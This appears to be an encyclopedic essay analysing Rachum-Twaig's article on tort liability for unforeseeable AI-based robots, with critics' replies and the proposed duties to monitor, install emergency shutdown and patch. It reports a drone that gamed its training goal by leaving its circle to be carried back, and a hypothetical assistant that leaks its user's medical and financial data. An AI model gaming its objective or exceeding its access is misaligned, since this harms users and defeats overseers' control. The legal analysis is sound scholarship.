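# Omri Rachum-Twaig's "Whose Robot Is It Anyway?" and liability for AI-based robots

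## Tort law and writing on robot liability before the article

*Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, by the Israeli legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig, was published in the fourth issue of the 2020 *University of Illinois Law Review*. Rachum-Twaig argues that American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, does not deal adequately with robots whose behavior humans cannot foresee or explain. Rachum-Twaig proposes keeping the existing rules and adding a few set duties. A designer, operator or user who neglected one of these duties would count as negligent without the usual proof.

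Rachum-Twaig defines an "AI-based robot" as any nonhuman agent, with a body or purely digital, that runs a program whose behavior is inherently unforeseeable or unexplainable to humans. This can include a chatbot, and one of the article's opening examples is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from other users. Microsoft shut it down in March 2016 after it posted racist and misogynist messages. Older software followed instructions a programmer had written, so anyone could trace a decision back to its source. In machine learning, the designers set a goal and the program finds its own way to reach it through repeated trials, and the designers may not know how it got there.

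The "or" in that definition matters because a robot can have one property without the other. It can do something that nobody predicted but everybody understands the next day, or something quite predictable for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Foreseeability matters a great deal in tort law, and more than explanation does.

### The tort rules at stake

State courts make most American tort law, case by case. Scholars usually cite it through the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. The Restatements are not binding, but many courts follow them.

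Negligence is the default rule. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. Duty is seldom the obstacle, and Rachum-Twaig expects courts to find that makers, operators and even users of robots owe one to potential victims. Breach is harder. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, in which Judge Learned Hand put the matter as algebra. A defendant is careless who leaves out a precaution when

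B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $100 sensor would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so leaving the sensor out is negligent. Make the chance one in ten thousand and the expected loss drops to $50, and the omission is reasonable. The sum needs numbers that somebody could have estimated before the accident, which is why a machine with no track record for a given kind of mishap is awkward for it.

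Foreseeability also matters to causation. The defendant's carelessness must be the "proximate" cause of the harm, and courts decide this largely by asking whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm. Few accidents are foreseeable in detail, so courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig gives the example of an autonomous car that crosses on a red light for some unexplainable reason. Nobody could have predicted that failure at that junction, but the harm passes the test because injuries and property damage are foreseeable when a car runs a red light. The result depends on how broadly the type of harm is described. Every robot accident is foreseeable if the description is "a robot hurt someone", and none is if the description is narrow enough. Rachum-Twaig treats the choice of description as more normative than technical, and much of the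 article depends on it.

Strict liability applies regardless of care, so someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity (blasting is the textbook case) is liable for the resulting harm even after taking every precaution. The usual economic justification is that the loss should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made this argument in 1972, and Rachum-Twaig follows them. For an ordinary consumer product, the party best placed to do this is normally the manufacturer.

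Products liability grew out of that reasoning and is less strict than its reputation. A seller answers for harm to people or property that a defect in the product causes, and the Restatement recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of a thousand. Care is no excuse here.
- A design defect runs through every unit. The maker built what it meant to build, but a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Some courts ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
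- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

Software errors are mostly design defects, since every copy contains them. Liability for defective design or warnings depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, which makes the standard close to negligence.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. The standard case is an employer whose employee injures someone while doing the job. This liability depends on control. Under the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee only if the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts) directs how the agent does the work or has the right to. An employer is not vicariously liable for harm an employee causes on a private errand, because the employee is no longer acting for the employer.

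### What earlier writers had proposed

In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck (2014) thought that a machine would eventually act for purposes of its own. His model was HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Vladeck argued that existing products liability law can handle any failure that traces back to a human's design, programming or instructions, however sophisticated the machine. For accidents that no one can fairly trace to a human, he argued that courts should impose strict liability without any reference to fault.

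Vladeck cites the litigation over Toyota cars that, according to their drivers, accelerated on their own as evidence that an unexplained failure need not defeat a claim. Engineers never identified a defect, but an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million, relying on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the doctrine that lets a court infer fault from an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without it. Toyota then took steps to settle some 400 pending injury cases. The example is less clear-cut than Vladeck presents it, because a 2011 NASA study had cleared the cars and attributed the acceleration to human error. The litigation shows that courts can award compensation without an explanation of the failure, but not that they identified its cause correctly.

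Vladeck imagines a pedestrian, Mrs. Arnold, who darts in front of a driverless car. Its designers have programmed it to avoid hitting a human at all costs, even by steering into a brick wall if its passengers would survive. Instead it brakes gently, which protects the passengers and the car behind but injures her. Her lawsuit would probably fail. The hardware worked, so there is no manufacturing defect, and ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about such a dilemma. Proving that a better design was possible would be prohibitively technical, and jurors might well find the car's choice sensible. Vladeck would make the companies that designed, programmed and built the car jointly liable as a "common enterprise", because they can spread the cost through prices while she cannot, and because a predictable rule saves everyone the expense of establishing fault. He also acknowledges that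 such cases may never arise.

Rachum-Twaig accepts Vladeck's diagnosis of machines without principals but rejects the premise that their victims must always be compensated. On an economic view of tort, a court should shift a loss only where doing so is efficient. On a rights-based view, it should do so only where the injurer had a duty not to cause the loss. Under either view, some victims will bear their own losses. This disagreement is about tort law in general rather than robots in particular, and it explains why the article does not simply adopt Vladeck's solution.

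The emphasis on foreseeability owes more to Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). Calo used the term "emergence" and avoided "autonomy" because, he argued, contemporary robots have nothing like intent. An emergent system solves a task in a useful way that no one specified in advance. If such a robot is sent to deliver a package and takes a route that injures someone, there is a victim but no obvious wrongdoer, since the owner neither intended nor expected the injury. Calo predicted that tort law might have to give foreseeability a smaller or different role and rely more on managing risk in advance, as environmental and financial regulation already do.

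Calo also saw a difficulty with *res ipsa*, the inference that helped the Toyota plaintiffs. The doctrine requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever did the damage. This is easy in the classic case, where a barrel rolled out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, but much harder in a hospital where several robotic systems, with different manufacturers and programmers, have all helped diagnose and treat one patient.

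One alternative to lawsuits is to supervise such machines before they do harm. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, posted online in 2015 and published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016, started from the view that the way people develop AI poses both practical and conceptual problems for the legal system. Rachum-Twaig reports that Scherer proposed a public authority dedicated to governing AI development. Calo had suggested a more modest Federal Robotics Commission, which would advise other agencies and courts. Like these plans, Rachum-Twaig's predetermined duties would set standards before an accident, but private lawsuits would enforce them.

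It was also unclear whether software is a product at all. Courts have mostly confined products liability to tangible things. Calo gives the example of a mushroom encyclopedia that was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous. A reader who relied on it would have no products liability claim, because the information in a book does not count as a product under that law. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, treated AI as a spectrum and proposed a way to decide whether a given system is merely part of a product under existing doctrine or belongs in its own category. Rachum-Twaig adopts the spectrum and limits the article to systems at the far end, where current doctrine is hardest to apply.

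In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey asked what a court can usefully order once the victim has won the lawsuit. They open with a drone that engineers were training to fly toward the center of a circle. When it got near the edge, it began to turn around and leave. Whenever it had strayed outside before, someone had switched it off and carried it back in, so the program had learned that leaving the circle was a quick way to the middle. Nobody had foreseen this behavior, but it was easy to explain once the engineers spotted the pattern.

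Lemley and Casey argue that remedies designed for people and companies fit robots badly. A threatened penalty changes a robot's conduct only if its algorithm counts the penalty as a cost, and punishing the owner makes little sense if the owner did nothing wrong. They suggest that the law might focus less on moral guilt and more on no-fault compensation, or at least on systems that "define fault differently". Rachum-Twaig proposes a system of this last kind. Lemley and Casey thank Rachum-Twaig for comments, and Rachum-Twaig thanks Lemley for reading drafts. Rachum-Twaig also adopts their article's definition of robots, which includes pure software. Calo's earlier definition required a physical body.

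### Why autonomous vehicles were a poor test case

Much of the liability literature was about cars. According to Rachum-Twaig, Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) suggested that the "malfunction" doctrine could cover programming bugs. Under that doctrine, a victim may prove a defect with circumstantial evidence that the product failed, without finding the faulty line of code. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin considered a future in which autonomous vehicles cause all car accidents. For that future, they favored a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims regardless of who was to blame, because it would be more efficient.

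Rachum-Twaig did not think cars were representative of AI-based robots. A driverless car pursues very specific goals in an environment tightly constrained by physical laws and traffic rules, so at least some of its behavior will be largely predictable, or explainable in retrospect. Even in Mrs. Arnold's case, where the car did something its designers had not intended, the result was about the most familiar type of harm in tort law, a pedestrian struck by a car. By contrast, one of Rachum-Twaig's hypotheticals involves a personal-assistant program that has access to its user's medical and financial information and passes it to a third party, perhaps in an attempt to help. The program's goal is open-ended, its setting has few fixed rules, and the harm is a loss of privacy, which products liability does not ordinarily cover.

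Rachum-Twaig says this choice of target may explain why the article reaches different conclusions from some of the writing on cars. The choice also leaves the article with less evidence than writers on cars had, since they could point to test mileage, crash statistics and a body of decided cases. Rachum-Twaig concedes that the definition of an AI-based robot may only partly describe the technology of the time, and directs the argument at future machines as well as some existing uses. The article offers mostly hypotheticals to a reader who doubts that machines will produce new types of harm, as opposed to old types in unexpected ways.

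### From the Hebrew University project to the article

The article grew out of a cyber law project at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Rachum-Twaig was a research fellow at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center while also teaching law at Tel Aviv University. The center supported the work together with Israel's National Cyber Directorate, as did a joint seed fund of the Universities of Geneva and Jerusalem for 2017–2018.

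An undated project statement, *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, shows the article's origin. The statement is broader than the article. It covers connected devices in general as well as learning machines, and includes the question of whether the devices' manufacturers should be strictly liable for cybersecurity breaches, which the article leaves aside. It lists four kinds of supplementary rule: a duty of oversight, "emergency back-doors", duties of instruction, and insurance-based solutions.

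The published article's list has three items: a duty to monitor, built-in emergency brakes, and a duty of ongoing support and patching. Monitoring recognizably develops from the earlier idea of oversight, and the brakes from the back-doors, although a back-door presumably meant a way into the machine, while a brake only has to stop it. The article drops instruction and insurance and adds patching. The same three items appear in a second undated summary on the same university site and in the abstract in a Tel Aviv University listing with the date March 19, 2019, so Rachum-Twaig had settled on them by then, well before the article reached print.

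The article also proposes less protection for companies that comply than the project statement did. In the statement, firms that adopted the tools "may be exempted from liability in tort" and would have the certainty they need to build a business. Under the article's proposal, a company that meets its duties escapes the presumption of negligence and products liability, but a victim who can prove actual carelessness may still sue.

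## Why the article says tort doctrine fails for unforeseeable robots, and how critics answer

A presumption of negligence is only worth adding if ordinary tort claims fail. Rachum-Twaig spends almost half of the article arguing that they do, first describing what is unusual about AI-based robots and then going through the doctrines one at a time. Most of the argument depends on the claim that some robots will cause kinds of harm nobody could have foreseen. Several later writers dispute that claim, or dispute that unforeseeability should help the companies that build the robots.

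### What counts as AI

Rachum-Twaig's definition of an AI-based robot separates the robot (the nonhuman agent) from the AI (the program it runs), which helps distinguish what the coders did from what the machine did. The definition includes only unforeseeable or unexplainable programs, so "AI" has a much narrower meaning than usual. An ordinary spam filter, which most engineers would call AI, may not qualify.

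How unpredictable a program is depends partly on how it is trained. In supervised learning, the designers label the training data and so steer what the program learns, while in unsupervised learning the program labels the data itself. Rachum-Twaig suggests that behavior may be even less stable in systems that keep adding new skills to old ones.

Tay's tweets were unforeseen but easy to explain, because Tay was learning from what people tweeted. The article's other opening example is a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two bots named Alice and Bob were learning to bargain. Facebook ended it after the bots began exchanging strings of repeated words that the developers could not decipher. Rachum-Twaig acknowledges that neither project did much damage, then imagines a future Tay with enough influence to start violent hate groups.

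### Harms, agents and foresight

Robots may cause kinds of harm that product cases have rarely involved. Besides the assistant that passes on its user's secrets, Rachum-Twaig imagines a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in, which could amount to false imprisonment. Robots that handle money could also cost people a lot without injuring anyone or damaging property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts are reluctant to award damages for it.

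Unforeseeable behavior does not cause this gap in the law. A human bookkeeper whose mistake costs a stranger money raises the same difficulty. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that the law recognizes the same types of harm whether or not an AI system was involved. The law could recognize more types of harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. That might cover the indiscreet assistant, however predictable its behavior was.

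A second problem is that tort law holds persons liable for their conduct, and a robot is not a legal person, so someone else has to answer for it. Rachum-Twaig considers treating the robot as the legal agent of a human or corporate principal. The principal would have to signal that the robot should act for it, and the robot would have to understand the signal. Even if a court accepted that, the principal would be liable only for its own carelessness, for example in choosing or supervising the robot, or vicariously, as an employer is for an employee. Vicarious liability depends on control, and Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone controls a machine whose acts they can neither predict nor explain. He allows, however, that a restaurant might well be liable for a robot that serves its drinks.

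Anat Lior defended the employer analogy in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), and the doubt about control looks too strong. The owner of a diner cannot predict everything a human waiter will do either. The Restatement's test is whether the employer has a right to control how the work is done, and an owner who can tell the robot which tables to serve, and switch it off, seems to have that right. A more serious difficulty is that vicarious liability holds an employer liable for a wrong that an employee has committed, and it is unclear what it would mean for a robot to commit one. Herbosch considers the whole discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents misplaced, since current law treats these agents as tools.

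The worry about agency persists in *Acting with AI* (2026), which argues that legal frameworks for assigning responsibility are breaking down as AI systems begin to pursue goals over sustained periods. But the paper does not treat these systems as full moral or legal agents. It draws on factors that tort lawyers already consider, including control, reliance and foreseeability.

The article's main concern is foreseeability. Rachum-Twaig argues that AI-based robots are unforeseeable by definition, because designers who could anticipate and settle every choice a robot would face would not need AI. Designers can add overriding rules, such as a ban on killing, but enough rules to make the robot fully predictable would reduce it to ordinary software. Anyone who wants such machines therefore has to accept considerable unpredictability.

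### Products liability and dangerous activities

Rachum-Twaig accepts that tort doctrine can handle manufacturing defects, since a robot can have a faulty part like any other product. The doctrine is harder to apply when the robot works as intended, because claims for defective design or inadequate warnings cover only foreseeable risks. Rachum-Twaig adds that unexpected behavior is part of what the buyer wanted, so a plaintiff who calls it a defect is objecting to the product's purpose. Even if a court found the risks foreseeable, the maker could argue that ordinary consumers also foresaw and accepted them.

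Herbosch would avoid some of these problems by classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Rachum-Twaig classifies software failures as design defects. Herbosch agrees that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, so the two disagree partly about which imperfect category to use.

Products liability also applies only to products. Many companies will offer robots as an online service rather than sell them, so Rachum-Twaig expects some harms to fall outside the doctrine. Herbosch finds this argument strongest where the manufacturer runs the system itself and charges for the output, but still expects courts to classify AI agents as products. Cecil Abungu writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) that courts and policymakers seem increasingly open to this.

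Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would avoid the question of fault. The Restatement tells courts to weigh six factors:

- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

Rachum-Twaig thinks four of these factors count against applying the doctrine. Robots will probably cause fewer accidents than machines that people operate, and no worse ones. They will also become common and be very useful. One factor supports applying the doctrine, because reasonable care cannot eliminate a risk that nobody can foresee. The location might occasionally support it too, as when a hospital leaves a patient's whole treatment to unsupervised AI equipment.

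### Negligence and the missing numbers

That leaves negligence, where Rachum-Twaig sees breach as the main difficulty. Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, so a court needs an estimate of how likely the accident was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $40 precaution would prevent a $500,000 loss. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 and omitting the precaution is negligent. But if people could only have estimated beforehand that the chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is anywhere from $5 to $500, and a court cannot decide whether the precaution was worth $40.

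To find negligence, the court needs only a reason to think that the chance was above 1 in 12,500, the point at which the expected loss equals $40. If it thought the two extremes equally likely, the average expected loss would be $252.50, and leaving out the precaution would be negligent. But it would need some evidence for weighting the extremes that way, and there may be none for genuinely new behavior.

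Rachum-Twaig is not entirely consistent about whether anyone can estimate the risk from robots. The article's discussion of dangerous activities relies on the prediction that robots will cause fewer accidents than human-operated machines, which is already a rough estimate of probability. One could reply that an overall accident rate is little help in working out how much a particular precaution would have reduced it. That seems right, but then the difficulty is in estimating the effect of particular precautions, not in estimating risk at all.

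For some systems, testing can supply the missing numbers. A program that reads medical scans may overlook a tumor for reasons nobody can reconstruct, but its maker can count how many known tumors it overlooks in trials. Herbosch describes how developers measure false alarms and missed cases separately, and how the acceptable balance depends on the use. In cancer screening, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, although too many false alarms would make the tool impractical. Testing works well for a narrow task that a machine repeats thousands of times, but it helps less with a household assistant that does something once, in circumstances no tester thought of.

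The cost of precautions in the formula is uncertain too. Rachum-Twaig asks whether people can take any precaution other than not using the robot if nobody knows what it might do.

Foreseeability also matters for proximate cause. Rachum-Twaig thinks a robot's unforeseeable act could often break the link between a developer's carelessness and the harm. Herbosch compares AI cases with medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have helped the patient. This comparison helps courts decide whether the carelessness affected the outcome, but not whether the harm was of a foreseeable type.

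Similarly, Ramakrishnan would bring the malfunction doctrine, which lets a victim use the failure itself as evidence, into negligence. This should help when nobody can explain what a model did, but less so when the defendant argues that nobody could have expected the failure.

### How much depends on the definition

Rachum-Twaig defines AI partly by its unforeseeability and then finds that doctrines based on foreseeability do not fit it. The conclusion follows for machines that meet the definition, but a definition cannot prove that any exist. The definition also covers some machines to which the argument does not apply, because a robot qualifies if its behavior is unexplainable, even when the type of harm is foreseeable, as when an autonomous car runs a red light.

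Rachum-Twaig accepts this about the car, but claims that machine learning may eventually make robots "capable of causing almost any type of harm". Even the type of harm would then often be unforeseeable.

The article's examples do not show this. A designer who gives an assistant someone's medical records and a way to send messages can anticipate that it might disclose them. A company whose robot controls the door locks can anticipate that it will sometimes lock in the wrong person. Designers in 2016 could have imagined that a chatbot learning from strangers on Twitter might post something racist. In each case the machine may cause the harm in a surprising way, but the type of harm follows from what the designers allowed the machine to do.

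Rachum-Twaig also argues that if courts describe harms broadly enough to make everything foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement will no longer limit liability, and people will pay for harms they could not have avoided. The concern about losing that limit is fair, but in predicting liability for unavoidable harms, Rachum-Twaig overlooks the rest of the negligence claim. A plaintiff who shows that a type of harm was foreseeable must still show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

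Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi to show that breach already works this way. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers, and nobody has to prove that either could have predicted the particular crash.

### Foreseeing a category of harm

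Herbosch argues that the unpredictability of individual outputs does not defeat a claim, because the type of output is generally foreseeable for existing systems. Some legal writing, in Herbosch's view, exaggerates the problem by giving these systems traits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical system with human-like general ability. Herbosch cites Yavar Bathaee, who had argued that an AI's decisions may be unforeseeable even to its creators. The answer applies equally well to Rachum-Twaig's premise. But Herbosch concedes that the objection may hold for AGI, and Rachum-Twaig is writing largely about future machines, so they may disagree less about the law than about which machines they have in mind.

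Herbosch describes existing AI as able to perform only specific, targeted tasks, and argued again in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. But the commercial agents that Abungu lists can book flights, operate desktop software and coordinate teams of sub-agents. Their developers have to anticipate many more kinds of harm than the maker of a spam filter does. This is more work, but it does not make the harms unforeseeable.

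Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a similar approach. As Abungu summarizes it, Weil would have courts hold developers liable when the developers could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil applies this to proximate cause, one of the two points where Rachum-Twaig thinks negligence fails. The approach would resolve many of the cases in Rachum-Twaig's article if courts adopted it, but they may not do so uniformly. Abungu also cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who think it is unclear how courts will decide what was foreseeable in AI cases.

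### Opacity as a design choice

Another answer is that developers choose opacity. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, start from abstraction, the standard engineering practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Where engineers draw a component's boundary affects who seems responsible for what. In the paper's hypothetical example, a program that helps doctors diagnose cancer learned from evenly lit images and misses a tumor in a picture with a bright light in the background. The lighting seems to be the doctor's responsibility if the designers specified evenly lit images as the input, but the designers' responsibility if they specified any image. The designers may have settled this for commercial reasons, or by oversight, long before anyone was hurt.

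Selbst and colleagues want courts to examine such choices before accepting them. They do not insist on a particular result, and they accept that the doctor and the developers may have been unable to foresee the lighting problem. But they suggest that AI errors may be common enough for a court to treat error in general as foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this specific error.

Abungu turns this into an argument for changing the law. Developers could build simpler and more transparent systems, such as decision trees. They choose large neural networks because these perform better, and they choose training methods that leave the program to find its own strategy. It would be unfair, Abungu argues, to let them escape liability because of an unpredictability that they engineered. Courts should therefore treat any personal injury as foreseeable, for the purpose of establishing a duty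 of care, if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. (Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people intended.)

In Abungu's example, a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In states such as New York, where courts examine duty in factual detail, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular error. Under Abungu's rule, the claim would go forward. The example is a useful correction to Rachum-Twaig, who treats duty as a low bar.

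But the rule would do little about the difficulties Rachum-Twaig emphasizes. Abungu leaves breach and proximate cause unchanged, reasoning that juries already handle them fairly, and the developer could still argue there that the harm was unforeseeable. The rule also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the user whose assistant gave away financial secrets.

There is also a good reply to the argument from choice. Nobody knows how to build a capable general assistant out of decision trees, so the developer must often choose between an opaque system and none. Abungu accepts that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from their benefits. Choosing opacity may be a good reason to make the developer pay, but it does not help the developer foresee harm.

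The best defense of the article is that neither developers nor operators can know which tests or safety measures would be enough. Abungu cites Rachum-Twaig among the writers who hold this view. A developer may foresee that its assistant could leak private information and still not know what a court would later expect it to have done. Herbosch, who is otherwise confident in existing law, admits that there is no single measure of an AI system's accuracy and that it is hard to say when a system is good enough. This uncertainty gives courts or legislators a reason to specify some precautions in advance, even if every type of harm that robots do turns out to be foreseeable.

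## The article's proposal: presumed negligence with safe harbors

Before recommending such precautions, Rachum-Twaig asks whether one general liability regime could deal with robot accidents without them. In economic terms, a good regime minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Rachum-Twaig considers strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance, and concludes that none does this reliably for AI-based robots.

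### Why no general regime fits

Strict liability is meant to fall on the party best able to weigh the risks, and some robot accidents involve such a party. A clinic that operates a medical robot usually knows more about the risks than the patient does. Parents who leave a general-purpose assistant to watch their children may know more about that situation than its maker. But if nobody can foresee what a robot will do, the designer, operator and user may know equally little about the risks. Strict liability would then be "inefficient, or no more efficient than alternative liability regimes".

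Calling strict liability "no more efficient" than negligence is a much weaker claim than calling it "inefficient". If the two prevented accidents equally well, a legislature could still prefer strict liability because it is simpler or fairer. Rachum-Twaig discusses fairness only briefly. Some writers think companies should pay because they profit from the risk, and he replies that users may gain more from a robot than its manufacturer does.

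Negligence gives both injurers and victims a reason to be careful. Injurers who take due care avoid liability, which leaves victims to bear their own losses. This works only if courts can set the right level of care, which Rachum-Twaig thinks will often be difficult or impossible for robots. If courts set the wrong level, people take the wrong precautions and lawsuits become more expensive.

No-fault insurance would avoid questions of foreseeability and fault. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider such a plan for robots. Producers of certain categories of robot would have to buy insurance, and a fund would compensate victims. Producers that insured themselves and paid into the fund would have limited liability. The Commission would choose between one general fund and separate funds for different sectors, and a registry would link each robot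 to its fund.

Rachum-Twaig sees the appeal of no-fault insurance but doubts that it would work as a general solution. It may lead to more accidents by weakening deterrence, although he is unsure how much deterrence matters when robots' behavior is unforeseeable. He is more concerned that the parties may be in different countries. A no-fault scheme replaces lawsuits, so everyone involved has to belong to it, but a robot may have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user. Drivers both cause and suffer car accidents, so it is reasonable to make them all buy insurance. With robots it is less clear who should pay the premiums, and insurers would struggle to price harms that nobody has seen before. He would still consider no-fault insurance for autonomous cars, and for medical robots in places with compulsory or collective health coverage.

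Borders and premiums do not look like such serious obstacles. Several American states and Canadian provinces have no-fault car insurance, as Rachum-Twaig himself notes, even though cars cross their borders every day. Insurers can adjust their prices as claims come in. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, note that liability policies are commonly renewed every year, and that customers with poor records may then pay much more. An insurer can charge more for a model of robot that causes more claims without knowing why it does. Adjusting prices this way is little help with the first robots of a new kind, or with rare disasters.

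### The three duties

Rachum-Twaig therefore keeps negligence and adds three set duties. These duties apply only where the ordinary rules fail because a robot's behavior is unforeseeable or there is no responsible human agent. Current law would still govern all other robot accidents.

The first duty is to monitor, an idea Rachum-Twaig borrows from cybersecurity. Anomaly detectors there raise an alarm when activity on a network departs from its normal pattern, so they can catch new kinds of attack. A similar monitor for robots would not need to determine why a robot did something. Alternatively, a second AI program could analyze a particular robot's tendencies and predict when that robot might cause harm. He wants monitors to alert people rather than block everything unexpected, since unexpected behavior is part of the point of such robots. Whoever did the monitoring would then have to warn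 potential victims.

Monitoring a household robot could easily turn into surveillance of the household, so Rachum-Twaig would also require "privacy by design", building privacy protection into a system from the start. Engineers could make the data anonymous, or monitor network traffic without reading its contents. These measures limit what they can detect. If a personal assistant sends its user's medical records to a stranger, engineers who monitor only the traffic might notice an unusual recipient, but they could not tell that the message contained medical records.

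Designers would also have to build in an emergency brake, either a way to shut the robot down or a button that turns off its intelligence. Rachum-Twaig thinks omitting one could count as a design defect. Manufacturers or operators who monitor a robot might have to shut it down remotely. But stopping the robot would sometimes be unreasonable, and a careless remote shutdown could itself be negligent.

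The last duty is to keep supporting robots after sale, which includes patching their software and recalling them if necessary. Existing law already imposes some duties to warn customers and recall products after sale. This is harder with robots because each one keeps learning from its own data and surroundings, so a fault in one may not exist in another. Designers would have to draw conclusions from monitoring data, either about a whole group of robots or about a single one.

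Rachum-Twaig assigns each duty to whoever is better placed to carry it out. Designers are mainly responsible for providing brakes and patches, while both designers and operators could monitor the robots. His examples of operators are a spa with robot masseuses and an online service whose robot DJ takes over the music at a party. End-users could also be liable to third parties, because a robot that learns from its user may pick up behavior that hurts someone else. He does not spell out users' duties, which could presumably include pressing the stop button or installing a patch.

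The victim does not have to show that a party could have foreseen the harm if that party neglected a duty. If the party complied, the victim has to prove actual negligence, though monitoring records may make this easier than it is today. Rachum-Twaig leaves ordinary defects to current law, so the protection from products liability is presumably meant for design and warning claims, although read literally it would also cover a robot with a broken part.

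The rule would make it hard for a company that had skipped monitoring to defend itself on foreseeability. If the company argued that nobody could have foreseen the accident, it would be supporting the use of the presumption, and if it argued that the accident was foreseeable, it would be helping the victim's ordinary negligence claim.

### One robot, four outcomes

Rachum-Twaig's example of a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar is a useful test of the proposal. Suppose a security company operates the robot for a family, and the robot locks in the grandmother, who cannot reach her medication and ends up in the hospital.

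If nobody had installed monitoring, the court would presume negligence, so the grandmother would not have to estimate how likely the mistake was or propose a better design. She could sue the designer for leaving the monitor out, the company for running the robot without one, or both, depending on who had the duty.

In a second version, the monitor alerts the security company, which ignores it. Rachum-Twaig would impose liability only on the party best placed to act on the alert, so the company would probably pay rather than the designer. If the grandmother also received the alert and could easily have released the lock, her carelessness might count against her.

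Ignoring an alert is not always careless, because anomaly detectors raise false alarms. Suppose the company's robots make 10,000 decisions a month about locking doors, and 10 of them wrongly lock someone in. The monitor catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 1 percent of the harmless decisions, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, about 8 percent, are real. If a wrongful lock-in does $20,000 of harm on average, the expected loss behind each alert is about $1,650. Under the Hand formula, it would be negligent not to make a $5 phone call, but reasonable not to send a $2,000 emergency team every time. The monitor's records give a court an estimate of probability that it would otherwise lack.

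In a third version, the company has met all its duties and responds promptly, but the records show that its technician forgot to register the grandmother as a resident. She can still win by proving this ordinary carelessness, which is why Rachum-Twaig calls the arrangement a "quasi" safe harbor.

Finally, suppose the technician did register her, everyone met their duties, and nobody was otherwise careless. The grandmother then bears the loss herself, unless she has insurance. The companies' compliance also rules out a design-defect claim. This result fits Rachum-Twaig's view that tort law should not compensate every victim, but this is also the case in which strict liability would help her most.

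### What the proposal leaves unsettled

Rachum-Twaig is inconsistent about who has the burden of proof after a company complies with the safe harbors. In the introduction, he says compliance shifts the burden of proving negligence "back to potential plaintiffs", and in Part V, which contains the proposal, he also requires plaintiffs to prove actual negligence. But in the conclusion he writes that including a shutdown function may "shift the burden back to the designer". This is probably a slip, because complying would give designers little protection if they still had to disprove negligence, and he ends the conclusion by returning such cases to ordinary negligence analysis, where the plaintiff has the burden.

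Rachum-Twaig does not say who would enact the duties. A legislature or an agency could publish them in advance, but a court would normally announce a new duty while deciding a case, too late for the first defendant to follow it. Different countries, or different American states, might also require different kinds of monitoring. This is a milder version of his objection to no-fault insurance, because one country can enforce a duty in its own courts without waiting for the others.

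The duties also need more detail. A law that only required a monitor would let a designer comply by installing a useless one. If the law required a reasonable monitor, a court would have to decide which dangers it should catch and how many false alarms are too many. The court would then be setting a standard of care again, though this would be more manageable because experts can test a monitor on recorded incidents.

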